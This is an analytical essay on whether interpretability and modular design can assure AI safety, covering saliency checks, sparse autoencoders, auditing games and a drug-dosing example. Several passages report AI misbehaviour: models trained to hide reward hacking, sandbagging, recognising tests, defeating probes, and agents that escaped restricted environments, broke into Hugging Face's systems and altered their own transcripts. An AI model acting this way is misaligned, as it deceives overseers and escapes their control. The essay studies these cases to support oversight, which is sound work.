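The researchers gave CORELS about 122 candidate conditions, and there are some 1.8 million ways to choose and order just three of them. To avoid trying every list, CORELS calculates the best score that any continuation of an unfinished list could reach. If that score is worse than that of the best complete list so far, it discards the unfinished list and all its continuations. Once no unfinished lists remain, the best list found is provably the best of its kind for the training data. The proof doesn't extend to other kinds of model or to new defendants.

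Angelino and colleagues tested the method on 6,907 people, repeatedly training on nine tenths of the records and testing on the rest. Rule lists of this form, with slightly different age bands, were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, if a medium or high score counts as a prediction of arrest. Accuracy varied by nearly two points from one test group to another, so the half-point gap means little. A list that used only age and prior offences did about as well. None of these results is impressive, because predicting "no arrest" for everybody would have been right 54% of the time (46% faced a new charge within two years).

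Both models wrongly predicted arrest more often for black defendants than for white ones, and more often missed later arrests among white defendants. The rule list doesn't use race, and anyone who reads it can see a likely cause: black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had longer records, averaging 4.4 crimes against 2.6 for white defendants. ProPublica had fitted its own model to COMPAS scores, with race as an input, but Rudin replies that this could not show that COMPAS itself used race. The error rates are unequal whether or not it did, and people can still dispute whether a tool that produces them is fair.

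Errors are also more likely on a long questionnaire. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130).

This well-known example is weaker evidence against neural networks than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if the company published it, so the comparison shows that keeping the model secret did not make it more accurate. More relevantly, Angelino and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between CORELS and eight other algorithms, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. But none of the eight was a neural network.

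### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off. Her claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables with meaningful columns like age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data was generated. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. An interpretable model did just as well and won a prize.

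To explain why this might happen often, Rudin uses the idea of a *Rashomon set*, which takes its name from a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. It contains all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\{f : L(f)\le L(f^{*})+\varepsilon\},$$

where *L* is a model's error, *f\** is the best model available and ε is the extra error that people will accept. Limited data often can't separate the good models from one another. Each Broward test group had about 690 people, so chance alone moves a measured accuracy of two thirds by about 1.8 points. A great many different models could fall within that margin, and Rudin argues that a large and varied set probably includes a simple one.

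This argument is a conjecture about what such sets tend to contain. Even if a simple model exists, it may be very hard to find. The argument also weakens as data grows. With a million test cases, the margin shrinks to about 0.05 points, so small but real advantages of complicated models become detectable.

Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, where a single pixel or sound sample means little by itself, but she thinks interpretable designs are possible there too. She describes networks that identify a bird by comparing its head or throat with learned examples, and reports that they are about as accurate as the black-box networks they are based on.

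### Saliency maps and scrambled networks

Rudin objects that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the map for classifying a photo as a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for classifying the same photo as a flute.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on the network at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that reflects its learning should change. In another test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network has learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels,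 so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one. The experiments used a large photo classifier and smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or clothing.

Two methods passed: the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would alter the output, and GradCAM, which works from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative gradients, and its hybrid with GradCAM produced nearly the same maps however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that outlines shapes in a picture without using any model.

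Some methods gave mixed results. After heavy scrambling of the network, the pixels that Integrated Gradients marked as counting for and against the answer no longer matched the original map. But its maps still showed the outline of a bird, so a person judging by eye could easily have taken them for explanations of a working network.

Later work made the verdict on particular methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that results depend on the images.

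In that 2021 paper, researchers made pictures containing both a digit and a shape, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The saliency maps highlighted whichever object determined the label, and both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified do respond when the network's weights are randomised, though the result depends partly on how this is done. A convincing saliency map is no evidence that the explanation is faithful, so explanation methods need to be tested against controls.

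### What imperfect explanations are good for

Scientists rely on descriptions that are partly false. Sullivan's example is the ideal gas law, which treats gas particles as if they never interacted. It works well at low pressure and high temperature, where the interactions hardly matter, and physicists know when to use another law instead. In a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, however, a distortion produced misleading results. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres and nitrogen from farms as travelling much further, so it overstated farms' share of the pollution.

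By this standard, an explanation may distort whatever makes no difference to the decision. Sullivan suggests checking this by removing every feature that the explanation treats as irrelevant and seeing whether the model's decision stays the same. Because the check works one decision at a time, it would partly answer Rudin's worry that users can't tell where an explanation fails. But Sullivan knew of no experiment that captured the check, and judged that LIME and similar methods often fall short as idealizations. People who want to hide what a model relies on can also make popular explanation methods give misleading results. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more hopeful about scientific uses, arguing that approximations can give justified understanding within known bounds.

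Explanations can also be useful simply by helping people make better decisions. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions with an AI's help. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw saliency maps, because they more often followed the AI when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. But in some other studies they cite, explanations made people defer to the AI more or lowered the joint performance of person and machine, and in one, empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones.

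The evidence is also mixed on whether after-the-fact explanations reveal a model's faults. Rudin mentions a network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. She concedes that even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed this. But Hatherley and colleagues also cite later work by Adebayo, which found that such explanations may fail to reveal misleading correlations of this kind.

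None of this contradicts premise 3. Radiologists made better decisions on average with the maps, which is a good reason to provide them, but this result is evidence only about the kinds of case in the experiment. Hatherley and colleagues themselves say that explanations are no "silver bullet" and should accompany training for doctors and monitoring after release.

### Accuracy without explanation

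Some philosophers would drop the demand for explanations and judge models by their reliability. In medicine, for example, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. On this view, hospitals should approve a model much as regulators approve a drug, for a stated use and after trials, and choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it would mean more missed diagnoses.

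The same reasoning applies to the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. The remedy is to use it only for questions on which it has been validated, whether or not people can read it. Readability might even encourage misuse, because people can easily mistake a readable model's rules for causes.

Several writers have called the preference for interpretable models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build one. This is a sensible point about adoption, since an accurate model can't help patients if doctors ignore it, but clinicians' preference for interpretable systems doesn't show that patients do better with them.

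Rudin and the defenders of accuracy disagree only when the black box is actually more accurate. The case for choosing it is then strong if the failures that matter are common enough to show up in trials and the conditions of use are stable. The case is weaker for rare catastrophes and for models that change every few months. Trials may also be less informative for a language model than for a drug, because the model may be able to detect that it is being tested.

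### What carries over to language models

Rudin's doubts about fidelity apply at least as strongly to language models. Any short account of why a model with billions of parameters wrote a certain paragraph leaves out nearly all of the computation, and readers can't tell from the account whether the missing part mattered. A chatbot will explain its answer on request, but fluent wording is no better evidence of fidelity than sharp edges in a saliency map. The scrambling test also applies to language models, because Adebayo and colleagues designed it for explanation methods in general. If an explanation stays the same after the weights are randomized, it can't be describing what the model learned.

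Agreement is harder to define for open-ended text than for a loan model with two possible answers, where matches can simply be counted. Two letters of legal advice can mean the same thing without sharing a sentence, or mean opposite things because one contains an extra "not". Someone therefore has to decide which differences count before a figure such as 90% agreement can be interpreted.

Rudin's proposal to use inherently interpretable models is the part of her argument that applies least well to language models. CORELS works because age and prior offences are already meaningful, and because the task requires only a yes or no. Nobody has a short list of rules that can draft a contract or answer questions about one. Researchers have built language models that are meant to be inherently interpretable, but the Broward County results don't show how well those models work.

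Companies also use language models for narrow decisions, such as sorting insurance claims, where Rudin's comparison with interpretable models is possible again. She proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. For claims sorting, this would take little effort and might show that the company doesn't need a language model.

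Her argument doesn't settle whether mechanistic interpretability is valuable, because that work need not imitate a model's outputs. Researchers can examine a network's internal activations with tools such as sparse autoencoders, then change them and check whether the output changes as expected. This can produce evidence that inputs and outputs alone can't provide. Whether premise 3 holds for language models therefore depends on how complete and faithful the resulting explanations can be.

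## What looking inside language models has shown so far

Anyone who has a language model's weights can record every number the model computes. Each layer represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*, which the next layer takes as its input. Researchers can also change these numbers partway through a computation and see how the output changes. Access is therefore complete, so premise 3 depends on whether people can work out what the numbers mean, and for how much of the model.

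### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

Most methods for reading activations assume that a model represents a concept as a direction, a pattern across all the activation values that grows stronger as the concept becomes more relevant to the text.

A *probe* is a small classifier that looks for one such pattern. To build a probe for fiction, a researcher runs fictional and factual texts through the model, records the activations **x** at one layer, and fits weights **w** and a constant *b* so that

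$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for fiction and close to 0 for fact. The model itself doesn't change. Probes are cheap enough to run while people are using the model, but each one detects only the concept its builder chose, and it may pick up information that the model carries and never uses. Researchers can check for this by *steering*: they add the direction to the activations, or subtract it, and see whether the model behaves differently. A direction may also depend on the texts used to find it. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, mentions a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to encode one simple concept until researchers tried a different dataset.

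A *sparse autoencoder* looks for patterns that nobody chose in advance. Researchers needed such a tool because single neurons in early language models mostly responded to a jumble of unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. The autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a very large learned set:

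$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Each **d***ᵢ* is a direction, and *fᵢ*, which is never negative, measures how strongly that direction is active. In a standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}),$$

so the autoencoder has to copy the activation accurately while keeping most of the *fᵢ* at zero. Researchers call the resulting patterns *features*. They, or another language model, then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

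*The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives examples of features found inside language models. Anthropic's researchers found features for "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating" and for musical genres that express discontent. When they amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean they had found about 3% of the total.

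The autoencoder's sum also fails to reproduce part of the original, the difference between **x** and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. To judge how much this error matters, researchers can feed the copy back into the model in place of the original. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing so at a single layer usually made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Autoencoders have changed since, but at the end of 2025 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, still reported significant error with "no signs of going away".

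*Circuit tracing* tracks how features activate other features. For a single prompt, researchers replace parts of the network with a more readable substitute built from features. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, discard the small contributions and draw the rest as a graph. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers can test this account by suppressing "Texas" and activating "California", which should change the answer to Sacramento if the account is right.

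A graph of this kind describes one prompt, and errors in the substitute network carry over into it. Anthropic's 2025 method also does not explain why the model attends to particular earlier words, which is sometimes what researchers need to understand. Experiments that switch a part off can mislead too because of *self-repair*, in which other parts of the network compensate, so the output barely changes even though the missing part normally matters.

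Some newer tools produce words directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training favours informative descriptions, because the rebuilding fails when a description leaves out too much. It doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. The *Jacobian lens* instead uses the average effect of small changes in activations to read out concepts at intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by discarding noisy measurements, and the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They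 ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

### Structure that nobody specified

The evidence is clearly against Boiten's claim that neural networks have no internal structure that relates meaningfully to what they do. In early work on image models, researchers found a neuron that detected cars by responding to wheels below a car body, and they could follow the connections that made it work. The Dallas example shows a comparable structure in a language model, where the parts also have a recognisable relation to the task.

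How far this extends is less certain. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on interpreting single neurons too early. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, treated each neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes much of the change to better tools and newer models.

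He also retrained InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early case for superposition. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. When he made ordinary improvements to the architecture and kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars, whereas the superposition theory predicts neurons that mix unrelated concepts.

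Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. The audits cover models with public weights, and testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished architectures, though at least some of the work probably carries over. A neuron's label, like any test result, covers only the kinds of text that somebody examined.

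Even if Cammarata is right, Boiten's practical complaint is still valid. A "Texas" feature isn't a module, because it has no specification or defined interface. Someone who knows what every neuron does still has to work out what billions of connections between them do together. Boiten was wrong that networks lack functional structure, but that structure doesn't let people verify the parts and then stop thinking about them.

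### Auditing games

Describing a model's internals is useful for safety only if it helps people discover things they would otherwise miss. To test this, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask others to find it.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known of these experiments in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to trick the model into revealing it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell whether access to the model's internals or to the data made the difference. Four teams and one model are also too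 few to estimate a success rate, and the same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator that could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. The behaviours included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and faked solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on sample conversations that displayed it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models, one for each combination.

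The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with its target, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The investigator did 16 runs with each tool on each model.

| What the investigator could use besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
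|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of plain text, from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Messages the model wrote in the user's place, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Answers with a forced opening, from many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are *black-box* tools, which work only with a model's inputs and outputs. Each relies on an extra model to write many different prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than plain chat.

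*White-box* tools, which use activations, gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with descriptions of their behaviour and given the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained with sample conversations. Where the researchers had explicitly penalised confessions, the tools lowered the success rate by between three and four percentage points on average. Sparse autoencoders were of little use overall, though they helped in some cases. For example, one group of models was sceptical about regulating AI. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with an autoencoder, which pointed to features about AI governance, and in 15 with a forced opening combined with many generated prompts.

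These results are weak evidence that the activations lack useful information. For the models that faked solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder identified features related to the input and output formats of competition problems. This was a strong hint, but the investigator responded by asking general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted its effort on these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tools and agents, and a more capable investigator might close much of it. The best black-box tool may also have succeeded partly because of the set-up, since asking for plain text is an obvious way to expose a model that has just trained on documents about itself.

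The experiment probably makes auditing look easier than it is for another reason: training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave a small, readable trace in its activations, while a fault that emerges gradually from ordinary training may be spread more widely. The scoring is also generous, since in a real audit nobody would tell the investigator which of its ten guesses was correct, or whether any was.

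Still, black-box tools don't always perform best. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an auditing game in which teams needed more than access to inputs and outputs to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

### Why critics expect no high assurance

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and published disappointing results in 2025. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than an ordinary probe, but it generally didn't. Autoencoders also performed poorly when used to help remove unwanted knowledge from models. The researchers had been measuring progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced activations, and they realised that this was a poor guide to whether it was useful. They cut back their work on the method, though they still think it is useful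 for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team went further and announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now chooses a concrete safety problem, tries the simplest method first and measures whether it works. Its reasons included self-repair, the remaining error in autoencoders, and the way newer models work through long series of actions with tools. The team saw some progress on inherently interpretable models, but no sign that the techniques would become cheap enough for the most capable systems.

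A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the change, arguing that important discoveries often come from curiosity and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have planned theirs by working backwards from an application. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought the change was overdue. He had left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, and he considered the disappointing outcome foreseeable.

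Hendrycks's main argument is that large networks resemble complex systems such as weather and societies, in which many parts interact and no short account of the parts predicts the whole. If a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave most of them out. He therefore prefers to study larger patterns in a model's activations, as meteorologists study pressure systems without tracking molecules.

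This is a good argument against expecting a complete explanation that one person could read, but a weaker one against trying to answer particular questions. A doctor can see a fracture on an X-ray without understanding every cell in the bone, and for some purposes it is enough to know whether a model represents a situation as a test. AI systems could also read explanations that are far too long for people, although people would then need a reason to trust those systems.

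A network may also have more than one good explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to search exhaustively. They found that different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several different algorithms could pass the tests researchers use to confirm that a network implements an algorithm. Passing such a test therefore doesn't show that an explanation is the only correct one. Tiny networks may be unusual in this way, and two explanations that agree on every input are equally safe to rely on. But it is a problem if they agree on every input researchers have tried and disagree on others, because premise 3 is about cases that nobody has tried. Rudin's concern about the fidelity of explanations therefore applies here too, even though these explanations come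 from inside the model.

Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, once believed that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards, but no longer does. He accepts that a deceptive model could fool people who only read its outputs. But he thinks many people then hold interpretability to a lower standard and overlook its comparable weaknesses. When interpretability tools find no deception, they may have missed it.

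A calculation shows how little a clean audit can mean. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability *p* that a model has a hidden fault, and uses a method that detects such faults with probability *d* and never raises false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a fault is still

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

On the AuditBench models that were easiest to audit, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs. At that detection rate, an audit that finds nothing lowers an initial 50% probability of a fault to about 12%. On the hardest models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and an audit that finds nothing lowers the probability only to 44%. Nobody knows which success rate is closer to the rate for faults that arise by themselves in new models.

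A model might also come to evade its monitors. Henry cites an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. Developers could accidentally cause something similar by training a model to satisfy a probe, since hiding the pattern it detects might be easier than changing the behaviour. Nanda concludes that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several. It is worth having if it detects some problems that other methods miss, even if it misses others.

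### The case for internal evidence

Amodei's essay makes the most ambitious case for interpretability. He argues that many of the dangers of AI come from ignorance of how it works. If people could see the mechanisms, they might be able to block whole classes of misuse instead of finding individual misuses one at a time, and to settle whether models are deceiving them. He compares asking a model about its intentions to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can be informative but is plainly unreliable. He wants something like an MRI scan that would be very likely to detect a wide range of faults. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on reaching this within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

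The clearest success so far, Anthropic's suppression of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, needed much less than that. Before release, Anthropic tested the model in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. It misbehaved in none, but in more than 80 it wrote that it suspected a test. Researchers then looked for directions in its activations that represented this suspicion. One method compared the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" with those for "The following is a real scenario". When they steered the model away from some of these directions, it mentioned tests less often and misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios, though the rate was between 0 and 5% under most steering settings.

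If Sonnet had behaved in the tests as it would in comparable real situations, 100 trials without misbehavior would have put its failure rate below about 3%. Changing the activations showed that this figure could not be relied on. Steering can damage a model in ways unrelated to tests, but steering in random directions had neither effect, so such damage is a less likely explanation. The results don't show that Sonnet was scheming. Anthropic thinks that noticing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even the worst steered version misbehaved slightly less often than the previous model, which did so about 11% of the time.

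DeepMind's researchers use the same episode to support their change of approach. Nobody needed to understand most of what happened inside Sonnet, and a direction derived from a single pair of prompts worked better than the much more complex sparse autoencoders. This supports interpretability work with modest aims, but gives little reason to expect a full account of the network.

Internal evidence became more common in audits during 2026. Anthropic used the tool that turns activations into text in its pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the tool found cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. In a separate experiment, AI investigators with the tool, even without the training data of a deliberately misaligned model, did better than those without the tool at working out what was wrong with the model.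 This result differs from AuditBench's, perhaps because an agent can use the tool's output more easily than a list of features. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes, describes similar work on Claude Mythos Preview, where an autoencoder found features that researchers labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

Investigators also want this evidence after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their restricted environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, but the agents had looked for ways to alter or delete those transcripts. METR found small successful alterations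 in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report, and METR couldn't run the main model again. Evidence that the agents hadn't written would have been useful to the investigators, but current interpretability techniques might not have supplied it. The agents worked through long tasks with many tools, and DeepMind says most existing techniques struggle with such tasks.

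Anthropic has used interpretability in its own investigations, including one into an incident during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites such investigations as one reason the company's interpretability team changed its focus. For years the team mainly tried to break networks down into understandable components and explain how these combine to produce behaviour. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention and tracing the causes of unwanted actions. Anthropic had pursued full reverse-engineering more prominently than any other company, and its shift came a year after DeepMind moved in the same direction.

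Lindsey's other reason is that models are revealing less of their reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. People or other models can read these steps and stop an agent that is planning something harmful. OpenAI said its current chain-of-thought monitor, which wasn't running during the July incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

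This safeguard works only while the important steps appear in the text. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model could plan a break-in without writing the plan down, a monitor would have nothing to read until the model acted. The plan would still have to exist in the activations, because the model computes everything there. Internal evidence therefore becomes more valuable as written reasoning becomes less informative, even if the tools for reading activations don't improve. Interpreting the activations may also become harder, since more of the reasoning will take place in computations that nobody can check against a written version.

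### Finding problems, counting them and ruling them out

Much of the disagreement about premise 3 comes from people applying different standards. Some ask whether interpretability can find some problems, while others ask whether it can estimate how many remain or prove that there are none.

Interpretability has found some problems. Researchers have used it to identify deliberately planted faults and to expose a weakness in the tests of Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, before its release. Premise 3 is therefore false if it means that inspection can't provide any evidence about untried cases. The Sonnet result also weakens the critics' case against combining methods, because internal evidence corrected a misleading test result that more tests of the same kind would have repeated.

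Nobody has yet met the standard of estimating how many problems remain. An auditor who finds *k* problems with a method that detects a fraction *d* of them should expect about

$$k\,\frac{1-d}{d}$$

more. Ten discoveries would imply nine or ten remaining problems at the average success rate for the easiest AuditBench models, 51.3%, but about 35 at the rate for the hardest. To choose between these figures, auditors need to know how often their methods detect faults that nobody planted, and they can't measure this without some other way of finding all the faults. AuditBench is still a step towards such an estimate, because it shows how much detection rates vary with training.

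Companies meanwhile make this judgement by argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely" in its models. This is an expert judgement without a measured error rate, and it draws on experience with earlier models, studies of deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. Several kinds of evidence are better than one, but they may share weaknesses. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make both the current assessment and the record of earlier models less reassuring.

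Proving that a network lacks a forbidden behaviour is much further off. It would take a complete account of the network, a demonstration that the account is faithful, and an argument that no input can lead to the behaviour. Current tools leave out part of every activation and explain circuits one prompt at a time. Even a complete list of features wouldn't be enough, since harmful behaviour could come from a combination of features that no one has seen active together. If the usual cryptographic assumptions hold, the hidden behaviours constructed by Goldwasser and colleagues also rule out any practical method that works for every possible network.

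Anthropic wouldn't need such a proof to meet Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems, and meeting that goal would be valuable. But detecting most problems isn't enough for uses in which a single failure would be catastrophic.

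## What modules offer an auditor

Recommending drug doses is a use of this kind, since one wrong dose can kill, so it makes a good test of premise 4, which relies on checking the parts. The following example, including its numbers, is invented. A hospital wants an assistant that recommends a dose when a doctor names a drug and the reason for prescribing it. Its engineers build the assistant from four parts:

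- The *record reader*, a language model, reads the patient's notes and fills in a form. The form has fields for age, weight, allergies and creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly.
- The *drug database* lists each drug's dose limits and the conditions that rule it out.
- The *dose calculator* works out a dose from the form and the database entry.
- The *rule checker* blocks the dose if it breaks a limit or if the patient is allergic to the drug.

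Only the reader contains a neural network, and it can pass only the form to the other parts. Each field on the form accepts one value from a short list.

### Testing the parts alone

Suppose that the dose depends on five inputs (age, weight, creatinine, drug and reason) and that each can take 20 values. Someone who treats the calculation as a single block has to test

$$20^5 = 3{,}200{,}000$$

combinations to cover them all. Now suppose that age, weight and creatinine affect the dose only through an estimate of kidney function, which one part of the calculator sorts into 20 bands. Testers can try that part on every combination of its three inputs, and then try the dosing part on every combination of band, drug and reason:

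$$20^3 + 20^3 = 8{,}000 + 8{,}000 = 16{,}000.$$

If both parts pass, the dose is right for all 3.2 million combinations, even though nobody has tested the whole system. A computer could run 3.2 million cases quickly, but someone has to determine the right answer for each, and a team of pharmacists could realistically review 16,000.

This reasoning holds only if each part always gives the same output for the same input and the three inputs affect the dose in no other way. If weight also affects the dose directly, the dosing part has four inputs, and the total rises to 8,000 + 160,000 = 168,000.

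The saving disappears if the kidney part writes a sentence instead of choosing a band. Even if it always uses the same words for the same patient, it may write a different sentence for each of its 8,000 input combinations. Testers then have to try the dosing part on 8,000 sentences with each of the 400 combinations of drug and reason, which makes 3,200,000 tests again. If the wording varies from run to run, as a language model's usually does, there are even more sentences to test. The saving therefore comes from the narrow interface, and a diagram with two boxes doesn't show how narrow the interface is.

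The record reader can't be tested exhaustively, because notes are free text. Testers have to sample, and the 3/*n* bound applies to the reader as it does to a whole model. But the results are easier to judge, because a nurse can compare a form with the notes field by field, whereas judging a dose takes a pharmacist who knows the case. Stoica and colleagues make the same point with the example of a holiday in Rome, where the plane ticket is easier to verify than the entire trip.

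### Tracing faults and replacing parts

Suppose a patient receives more than twice the right dose. The patient's weight is 154 pounds (about 70 kilograms) in the notes but 154 kilograms in the logged form. When engineers rerun the calculator on that form, it returns the same dose, which would be correct for a 154-kilogram patient, so the fault is in the reader module. With a monolithic model, the engineers would have only the notes and the dose to examine.

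Stoica and colleagues describe this kind of search in a database engine, where an engineer finds the faulty component, then the faulty function inside it, then the faulty instructions. In the hospital, the search stops at the reader because nobody has specified the parts of its network. For such components, Stoica and colleagues suggest swapping in an equivalent and testing statistically whether the whole system's performance changes.

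The hospital might next replace the reader. Testers would have to sample the new reader's forms, but they would not need to retest the calculator, because their earlier tests covered every form that any reader can produce. If the old reader had passed on free text, those tests would have covered only that reader's wording. Schuler and colleagues propose a general rule that a change behind a stable interface should require new checks only of the changed part and its boundaries. For learned parts, they would let the interface also specify statistical properties, such as how well stated confidence matches accuracy.

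It is uncertain whether this works for language models. Stoica and colleagues leave open whether anyone can predict how an application will perform after one model replaces another. A new record-reading module could be as accurate as the old one on average but make more mistakes with children's records, where an error in weight matters more. The replacement would still meet a specification that covers only average accuracy.

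### Reading the messages

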